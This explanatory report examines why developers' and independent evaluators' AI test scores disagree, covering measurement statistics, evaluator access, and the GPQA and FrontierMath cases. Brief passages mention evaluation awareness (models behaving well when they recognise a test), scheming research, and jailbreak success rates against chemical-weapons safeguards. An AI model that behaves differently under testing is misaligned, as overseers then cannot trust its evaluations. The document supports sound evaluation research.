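# What disagreements between AI developers' own evaluations and independent evaluations reveal about uncertainty

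## Who tests AI models and what a disagreement between them is

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model before releasing it and publish many of the results. Outside organisations test some of the same models and sometimes get different results. For example, a developer may report that its model solves 80% of a set of problems, while an outside organisation finds that it solves 70%. A developer may also conclude that a danger is unlikely, while an outside reviewer thinks there is too little evidence to judge.

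Anthropic says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that it uses evaluation results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what its next round of safety research should address. It also explains that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the new model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

A developer-run evaluation is a test that the company behind the model runs and reports itself. An independent evaluation is a test or review by an outside body. How independent an evaluation is depends on how much the outsider can see, who funds the work and whether the outsider may publish freely.

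### Scores, attacks and written judgements

The most familiar kind of result is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. Marking is easy when each question has one correct answer. For open-ended questions, testers often use a second AI model to mark the answers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes giving the marking model rubrics from subject experts and calibrating its marks against those of human experts.

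Even a simple safety score depends on the evaluator's choices. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get the top score, so the company averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of helpful answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. Different weights could change the ranking. Benchmarks also overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three traits explain most of the differences between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight benchmarks are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent results would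 be.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, for instance by persuading it to answer a request it would normally refuse. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because someone with more skill or time might have succeeded. The AI Security Institute notes that its red-teaming covers fewer areas than automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once. Some testers report how often their attacks succeed. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates hold only for the kinds of attack that Gray Swan tried, even though they look like benchmark scores.

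A written risk judgement is an argument that ends in a verdict such as "low" or "very unlikely". For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely (misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). It then lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Such a judgement draws on scores and red-team findings, but also on evidence that outsiders seldom see. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for instance, lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

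Two people can therefore accept every number and still reach different verdicts. METR, the outside evaluator, wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. Disputes about benchmark scores mostly concern the first question, and disputes about risk judgements mostly concern the second.

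Developers gather all this in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, the model's refusals and its behaviour when it works on a computer by itself. It also includes a summary from an outside evaluator, so readers often find both sides' results in a system card.

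### The setup around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To repair a program or carry out a research project, it needs software that sends it prompts, runs the tools it calls, keeps notes and lets it try again after an error. This software is called a harness, or "scaffolding" by some evaluators. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. The AI Security Institute's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting how random the answers are, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards and building a better harness. When it described these methods, the institute thought it was still far from being able to claim that it had reached the limit of what a model can do. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their setup on the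 same tasks they later score. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another.

The configuration is everything that determines what a test measured: the model version, its reasoning effort (how much working it does before it answers), the harness, the time and computing budget, and the safeguards in force. Many disagreements start when headlines report a score under the model's name alone, because the score applies only to the configuration tested.

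### The outside evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems handle long tasks on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR estimates that a model succeeds half the time. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports since 2023 and marks twelve as partnerships with a developer. The other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement.

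Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are, and it can draw on government knowledge of national security threats. It has not certified models as safe, because it considers the science too young.

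Three other organizations work mainly with benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs models on public tests and on its own, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, which people can solve without special training, and keeps some secret so that developers cannot train on them. Artificial Analysis, a company, compares models across many benchmarks. For its safety index, it tests closed models through the developers' own APIs and runs models with downloadable weights locally, without the filters a provider might add.

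The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including a US government centre and specialists in biological risk, but found no mention of any for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Not every outside contribution produces a number to compare with the developer's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an outside review of the company's methods for estimating the worst misuse of its open model gpt-oss. Few others have the infrastructure needed for the experiments, so the assessors recommended changes instead of repeating them.

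### What outsiders can see, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access by depth. An evaluator with no early access must wait for release and use the public interface, where safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep the sample small. Black-box access before release lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers. It may also include a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, and the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before its answer. The trace can help an evaluator judge whether a model is unable to do a task or is declining to do it. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, which lets the evaluator estimate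 performance from fewer samples. White-box access gives a full view of the internals.

Most pre-release testing has been black-box, though the terms of that testing vary a lot. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the purpose is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

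Outside testers often have little time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, and METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. The Future of Life Institute recorded longer windows of three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. But in July 2026 testers told Axios that they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks, and that several teams might share one connection with a usage cap (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

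The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Work that includes tailored elicitation takes one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun tests that failed. If evaluators start early, however, the model may change before release. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and the model came out on November 9.

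### The gap and the true uncertainty

The gap is the difference between the developer's result and the independent result for what is presented as the same property of the same model. The two sides may have studied different things. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that its measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), which had tested the model on five tasks, asked whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic, and added that it had not set out to verify any specific threshold in the company's policies. The two findings agree, but Anthropic and METR did not measure the same quantity.

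True uncertainty is the range of values that stays credible once one has counted every source of error, including those missing from either side's error bars (the margins that testers print around a score, usually to allow for chance). It is tempting to read the gap as a measure of this range. A little algebra shows why that fails. Call the true value T. Suppose both sides share some error s, and that the developer has a further error d of its own and the outsider a further error i. Then:

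developer's result = T + s + d

independent result = T + s + i

gap = d − i

The shared error has dropped out, so the gap carries no information about it. The errors d and i can also cancel each other.

The uncertainty about a model's performance can be smaller than the gap between two reported scores. In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that a model solves 80% of a benchmark's problems, and an outsider reports 70%. The developer gave the model five attempts at each problem and counted any success, while the outsider gave it one. The benchmark is large and both sides ran it many times, so each figure is accurate to within one point. Once both have published their rules, readers can tell that the model solves between 69% and 71% of the problems in one attempt and between 79% and 81% in five. Each range is two points wide, while the reported scores differ by ten.

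Suppose the developer's score is still 80% and the outsider's 70%, but many of the answers had leaked into the model's training data. This leak, called contamination, raises both scores, and the model might solve only half of fresh problems of equal difficulty. A reader who suspects contamination and has no fresh test to consult should treat anything from perhaps 45% to 80% as credible. That range is 35 points wide, so the 10-point gap between the scores is not an upper bound on the uncertainty either. Averaging the scores to 75% would not help, because the model's true score may be below both. If the outsider had also found 80%, the gap would have been zero, but the leak would have been just as damaging.

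Sometimes the range has no known upper limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not determine one for the model's capability from the results. Two evaluators could get the same score on tasks like these and still not know how much harder a task the model could complete.

### What could produce a gap

Six explanations are in play. Each leads one to expect a gap of a certain size and direction.

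| Explanation | Size of the gap | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: each side used a finite number of questions and runs. | Usually small, and smaller with more questions and runs. | None. The developer should come out below the outsider as often as above. |
| Different setups: the two sides tested different versions, harnesses or budgets. | Possibly large, but it should close when one side copies the other's configuration. | Towards the side with the better elicitation, often the developer. |
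| Different scoring rules: the same behaviour counts as a success for one side and a failure for the other. | Anything from nothing to enormous. It should close when both mark the same runs by one rule. | Towards the side with the more lenient rule. |
| Incentives: one side gains from a particular result and makes or reports its choices accordingly. | Perhaps modest on any one test, but persistent across many. | Towards whatever suits that side. For a developer, this means higher scores on abilities it advertises and lower ones on dangers. |
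| Conflicting readings: both sides know the evidence and weigh it differently. | Often not a number at all. More testing may leave it as it was. | Towards alarm on the side that demands more proof of safety. |
| A shared error: the same mistake affects both sides. | Little or none. | None that a comparison could detect. |

Some of these predictions coincide. If a developer gets a higher score than an outsider on a programming benchmark, either better elicitation or self-interest would explain it. Tests of dangerous abilities separate the two explanations more clearly. A developer that is better at drawing out its model's abilities should find more skill at, say, planning a cyberattack than an outsider does, while one that leans towards convenient results should find less. The causes can also combine, as when a company picks a generous harness because it makes for a better headline.

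Errors shared by developers and independent evaluators are the hardest to look for, because there may be no disagreement to prompt a search. Examples include contamination and evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) describes as a model's capability to tell testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour to match. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could get the same good results from its developer and every independent evaluator.

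## Measurement error within one evaluator and between evaluators

Chance is the simplest explanation for a gap between two scores. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so its score would vary a little between tests even if nobody changed anything. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate the likely size of this variation. Chance alone can explain a gap no bigger than that, though the gap may still have other causes.

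GPQA Diamond is a good example because the leading developers and many outsiders run it. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the 198 come from a larger set of 448. The makers kept the questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

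### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average mark is p. With probability p the mark lies 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. The average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, is therefore:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

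Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and taking the square root brings it back to the units of the score:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For a model that answers 85% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the underlying score about 95% of the time, so a reported 85% is compatible with an underlying score anywhere from 80% to 90%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,275 questions.

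Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also points out that the simple formula for it fails when questions come in groups. For example, a reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. For Anthropic's models, the simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, and a version that allows for the grouping gave 1.34.

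### Question error and run error

Two kinds of chance go into the 2.5 points. Question error comes from the choice of questions, since another 198 of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. Run error comes from the model's own inconsistency when it answers the same question again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. If a tester runs each question K times and averages the marks, then:

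variance of the score = (Q + R/K) / n

Q is the variance of the model's success rate across questions, and R is the average variance of its repeated answers to a single question. Running each question more times reduces the error from R but not the error from Q.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, found that success rates on many benchmarks roughly follow a beta distribution. Under that pattern, Q and R each equal half of p(1 − p). For a model at 85% on GPQA Diamond, the question error and the run error of a single run are then 1.8 points each. Because the squares of the errors add, the total error is 2.5 points. Averaging sixteen runs would cut the run error to less than half a point, but the total would still be about 1.8 points.

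Whether question error matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across all similar questions. The usual standard error is suitable for the second but too large for the first. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly across similar questions.

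Developers and outside evaluators normally use the same benchmark questions. If the 198 questions happen to suit the model, they raise both scores, so the question error cancels out of the gap between them, like any other shared error. Only the two sides' run errors remain, and the gap has a standard error of √( R(1/K₁ + 1/K₂) / n ), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs on each side. For the model at 85%, this is 2.5 points if each side runs the benchmark once and 0.6 points if each runs it sixteen times. Combining the two sides' published error bars in the usual way would give 3.6 and 2.6 points, because those bars include question error. With sixteen runs a side, this overstates the role of chance by a factor of about four.

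Comparing two results on the same questions is called a paired comparison. Wang likens it to ranking two students. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may only have been easier. The same two marks on a single exam are better evidence of a difference. Miller calculates that the smallest difference between two models that a paired test with 198 questions would detect four times out of five is 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Two evaluators testing one model in the same way can detect smaller differences, because the same questions are hard for the model in both tests. Under Miller's assumptions, the smallest detectable gap between them would be 11.5 points with one run each and 3.6 points with ten.

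A proper paired comparison needs both evaluators' results for each question. Epoch AI keeps the prompt, answer and score for every question it runs. If a developer publishes only a percentage, readers can estimate the run error from a pattern like Wang's, but they cannot check whether the two sides disagreed on a few questions or throughout the benchmark.

### Developers' GPQA scores against an outsider's

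Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results for one model from each of eight companies with the scores published at release. Seven of those published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported one, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Difference | Standard error of independent score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
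| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (third party's score) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

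The last column shows the result of a z-test, which divides each difference by the standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time. None of the eight differences is close to either threshold. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores match its own closely and that systematic overestimation seems rare.

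The test found no differences large enough to suggest gross exaggeration, but it was not precise enough to detect small ones. Epoch AI treated its own score as the truth and used its own standard error to set the range within which an honest developer's score should fall. However, it usually runs GPQA Diamond sixteen times, so nearly all of that standard error is question error, which cancels when both sides use the same questions. Including it made the range so wide that a developer's score had to be 3.9 points above Epoch AI's to stand out for Grok 4, and 6.3 points above for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If all seven developers had published scores exactly three points higher than Epoch AI's, all seven would have passed the test.

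Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, a pattern that testing each score separately does not detect. The average difference over all seven is 1.1 points. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the developers' scores would be higher in at least six of the seven comparisons about one time in sixteen. A t-test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average difference. If the true average difference were zero, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about one time in forty.

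This is fair evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher than Epoch AI's, at least on this benchmark, but weak evidence of anything improper. A gap of 1.1 points is about two questions out of 198, and a developer could gain that much by using a prompt that suits the model or reporting the best of several runs. Epoch AI could also have caused the gap by testing the models slightly badly, and it acknowledges that its method would not reveal a bias in its own evaluations.

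Choosing one model per company also left out a much larger gap. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% over sixteen runs, with a margin of three points. That is a z of 3.3 even by the blunt test. Epoch AI believed the two sides had used different settings, but it could not tell which setting was responsible because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures (which control how random a model's answers are).

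### How evaluators run the same benchmark differently

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared several widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that they differ, even though the test should be about as easy to reproduce as a benchmark can be. The tester sends the model a question with four options and checks which letter comes back. A program from the research group EleutherAI sets the temperature to 0 by default, while two from OpenAI default to 0.5 and 1.0. The programs also word the instructions differently, and some add a general instruction, such as telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

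Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It called the differences insignificant, given that the benchmark has only 198 questions. That reason is weaker than it seems, because every setting was tested on the same questions. Epoch AI also found that repeated runs with a single program varied over a similar range, which is more convincing evidence. The wording of the prompt may therefore have had little effect on this model's scores.

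The way evaluators access a model adds more measurement error. Independent evaluators often run open models through commercial hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that scores depended on the host for every open model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and some refused requests that came too fast. The reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon's service through the intermediary that relayed the requests, so gpt-oss performed the same there at low, medium and high effort. In this experiment Epoch AI retried failed requests and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers, whereas it normally makes sure that no errors remain in its public results.

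Nearly all of these faults lower a score. A developer that runs its own model on its own machines should avoid most of them, so honest mistakes by outsiders can make developers' reported scores slightly higher than independent ones, just as flattering choices by developers can. Epoch AI also found that hosts were noticeably worse at running newly released models than established ones. Outside evaluators are therefore most likely to encounter these faults soon after a release, when they want to publish.

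Larger collections of scores contain the same kind of disagreement, often between parties that did not build the model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, lists three published results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems. Red Hat AI reported 92.9%, NVIDIA 90.4% and Li Auto 89.5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem, so chance could explain the difference. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between two results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge test, where NVIDIA reported 58.3% and the benchmark owner's leaderboard shows 45.3%.

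Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. (Among all model-and-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%.) The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. If Wang's pattern holds, two single runs of a model that gets half the questions right on a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond would differ by more than five points about one time in six. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be only sampling error. Developers also publish little that would help readers explain the disagreements. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' entries included about 17% of the basic settings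 needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries included none.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and dark uncertainty

Chemists and physicists face the same problem when several laboratories measure one sample. An international family of standards, ISO 5725, sets out how to study it. Repeatability is how closely a laboratory's results agree when it repeats a measurement in the same way. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same thing. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, give the underlying model:

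result = μ + L + E

The general mean is μ. L is an offset that belongs to the laboratory and stays the same each time it measures, and E is a fresh error in each measurement. Because the laboratories' offsets differ at random, statisticians call this a random-effects model. The variances add up:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

In AI evaluations, E corresponds to sampling error, and the spread of L corresponds to variation between evaluators. An evaluator that runs a benchmark sixteen times learns a lot about E but nothing about its own L, because it uses the same prompt, software and way of reading answers in every run.

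Laboratories' own error statements tend to miss error that differs between laboratories. *Dark uncertainty* (Thompson and Ellison, 2011) compared the uncertainty calculated for individual results with the spread across laboratories, for a range of methods in analytical chemistry. The calculated uncertainty was generally much smaller. The missing part is dark uncertainty, which laboratories can't detect until they compare their results.

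Disagreement between measurement methods is a problem even in fields with far better instruments than AI testing has. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) describe an industry plan to measure the width of lines on computer chips to within 0.17 nanometres by combining several methods. The statistical models for doing this assume that the methods agree, but they often don't. Combining inconsistent results as if they were consistent understates the uncertainty.

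Part of the dark uncertainty in AI testing comes from choices that a single evaluator could vary but usually doesn't. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studies tests in which one AI model marks another's answers. The usual standard error leaves out the effect of changing the marking model or the wording of its instructions. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than a standard error that included these choices, so the margin of error should have been about two to three times as wide. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the usual standard error shrinks while the effect of the marking model stays the same.

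Scores can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Issues in Science and Technology's *Build Confidence in Science by Embracing Uncertainty Rather Than Chasing Reproducibility* (2025) criticises the habit of assuming that when two studies disagree, one is right and the other wrong. Without fraud, both probably contain useful but incomplete information. That is a sensible starting point for benchmark scores too, but some offsets are plain errors, such as those caused by the hosting faults that Epoch AI found, and evaluators should correct these before anyone averages the scores.

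### Three evaluators who disagree

A hypothetical case shows how much the evaluators' offsets can matter. Three competent evaluators test one model, each drawing its own questions from the same large pool. Their scores are 80%, 74% and 62%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, and the average is 72%.

If sampling error were the only error, the average of three such results would have a standard error of 2.5/√3, or 1.4 points, and a 95% interval from about 69% to 75%. But two of the three evaluators' results are well outside that interval, so there must be another source of error.

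The random-effects model estimates how much the evaluators' offsets vary. The scores differ from their average by 8, 2 and −10 points. The squares of these differences add up to 168, and dividing by one less than the number of evaluators gives a variance of 84. Sampling error accounts for 2.5², or 6.25, which leaves 77.75 for the offsets. The square root of 77.75 gives a between-evaluator standard deviation of about 8.8 points, more than three times the error each evaluator reported.

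The standard error of the average is now √(84/3), or 5.3 points. A range based on that figure alone would be too narrow, because three evaluators give only a rough estimate of the spread. A 95% interval that allows for this runs from about 49% to 95%. More questions would hardly help. If all three evaluators eliminated their sampling error and the offsets stayed the same, the standard error would fall only from 5.3 to 5.1 points. A fourth evaluator would help more than any amount of extra testing by the first three.

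The average estimates what a typical evaluator would find, which may not be the number a reader wants. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do has reason to examine how the first evaluator got 80%, provided that its result was sound. The calculation also assumes that the offsets average to zero, so the 5.3 points leave out any error that all three evaluators share.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes an exercise in late 2024 in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the US institute got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The American and British margins were 0.3 and 0.4 points. The same arithmetic puts the between-evaluator variation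 at about 4.7 points, more than ten times either margin. However, this variation reflects the prompts more than the institutes, because the three deliberately wrote different prompts to see how the results would change. The US institute had spent extra time on its prompt and had told the model to reason step by step.

They had no such plan for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which all three used the same general method and two used identical worked examples. Singapore still got 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how long they let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the published figures, the between-evaluator variation fell from about 3.3 points to 0.7, though the model and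 the questions had not changed. No one could have learned from the error margins that the code was at fault, and extra runs of the faulty program would have made 89.9% look more certain.

### Why two evaluators are too few

Most disputes about a score involve only a developer and one outsider, so any estimate of the spread rests on a single difference. If they report 80% and 70%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the formula gives a between-evaluator variation of 6.6 points. But the standard 95% interval for the total spread (between-evaluator variation and sampling error together) runs from about 3 points to 226. The upper end is more than twice the length of the 100-point scale, so two results set no useful upper limit on the spread.

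A small gap is just as hard to interpret. Suppose evaluators vary as much as in the example of the three, so that the total spread is about 9.2 points. Two evaluators picked at random would land within three points of each other almost one time in five. Anyone who took their agreement as proof of a precise measurement would be badly wrong, and the formula would not reveal the mistake, because it would estimate the between-evaluator variation at or near zero.

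More runs by the same two evaluators would not solve this. In Takeshita and colleagues' formulas, once run error is negligible, the standard error of the between-laboratory variance, as a share of that variance, depends only on the number of laboratories. It is 71% with three laboratories, 43% with ten, and 20% with fifty. They simulated no fewer than three laboratories, and they warn that their methods perform worse with very small samples.

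In the random-effects model, evaluators are interchangeable and their offsets are as likely to be positive as negative. But when one of the two evaluators developed the AI model being tested, its offset may tend to be positive, because a developer knows its model better than an outsider does and gains from a good result. The average of the two scores would then be biased upward by half as much. Separating this bias from ordinary variation between evaluators would take several outsiders testing the same model on the same benchmark, which seldom happens. Of the nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had results from only one party.

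## When the two sides tested different versions or setups

A developer and an independent evaluator can both measure correctly and still publish scores tens of points apart if they test different configurations of a model. They may also use different test questions, even when both name the same benchmark.

### OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI developed with OpenAI funding. Most rival models scored around 2% at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for o3.

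The scores were about 15 points apart, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large. OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, so the standard error of the difference is less than four points.

The most direct evidence points to the amount of computing as a cause. Dataconomy reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", where the model uses a lot of computing on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower score, and Epoch AI noted that this score matched its own later result, which had seemed to contradict OpenAI's.

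The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was tuned for chat and products and came in smaller computing tiers than the version OpenAI tested in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimised the production model for real-world use and speed.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the benchmark's methods, adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and lists the different problem sets as another possible cause. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If OpenAI's 180 problems were all among the 290 and included all 29 that o3 solved, o3 would still have scored only 16% on OpenAI's set, so something other than the problem sets must account for the rest of the gap.

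Nobody has settled how much each of the four causes contributed to the gap. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and offers its explanations only as possibilities. Separating the causes would take more runs that change one thing at a time, such as testing the December version of o3 in Epoch AI's harness on Epoch AI's problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem because they were increasingly running into the old limit. This makes the computing explanation more believable, though it does not prove that the old limit held o3 back in April.

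The gap had been even wider for the smaller o3-mini. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, at high reasoning effort and with a tool for running Python code, while it scored 11% at high effort in Epoch AI's harness. By the same arithmetic, the choice of problems could have raised Epoch AI's figure to 18% at most.

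The two sides also found different patterns across difficulty tiers. OpenAI's score on the hardest tier was 28%, almost as high as its overall score. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at medium effort and found that it did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Perhaps OpenAI's setup helped most on hard problems, where longer work helps more, but the lower reasoning effort or a different mix of problems could also explain the difference. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying that "we lack full insight into their methods".

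Running the old models on the current benchmark would not settle the matter either, because the benchmark has changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, so scores on the old and new versions are results on different tests.

### New versions and larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview twice, and the results show how much a model's version can matter. The tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the model (a copy saved later in its development) was the first to complete both of the institute's ranges. It completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no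 model had completed before, in three of ten. Anthropic had not renamed the model, so a reader who knew only the name would have thought that AISI had contradicted its own earlier report.

Evaluators usually set a model's budget in tokens, the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. For years, a larger budget hardly improved results in tests of hacking skill, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a failed step. This changed with models released around November 2025. When AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models unusually large budgets, the newer ones made better use of them. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

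AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If b is that number, two evaluators who use budgets B₁ and B₂, and agree on everything else, should expect:

gap = b × log₂(B₁ / B₂)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. An evaluator who allowed this model 100 million tokens would then get a score about 18 points higher than one who allowed 10 million, even if neither made an error. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, but it shows how ordinary differences in token limits can produce large gaps in scores.

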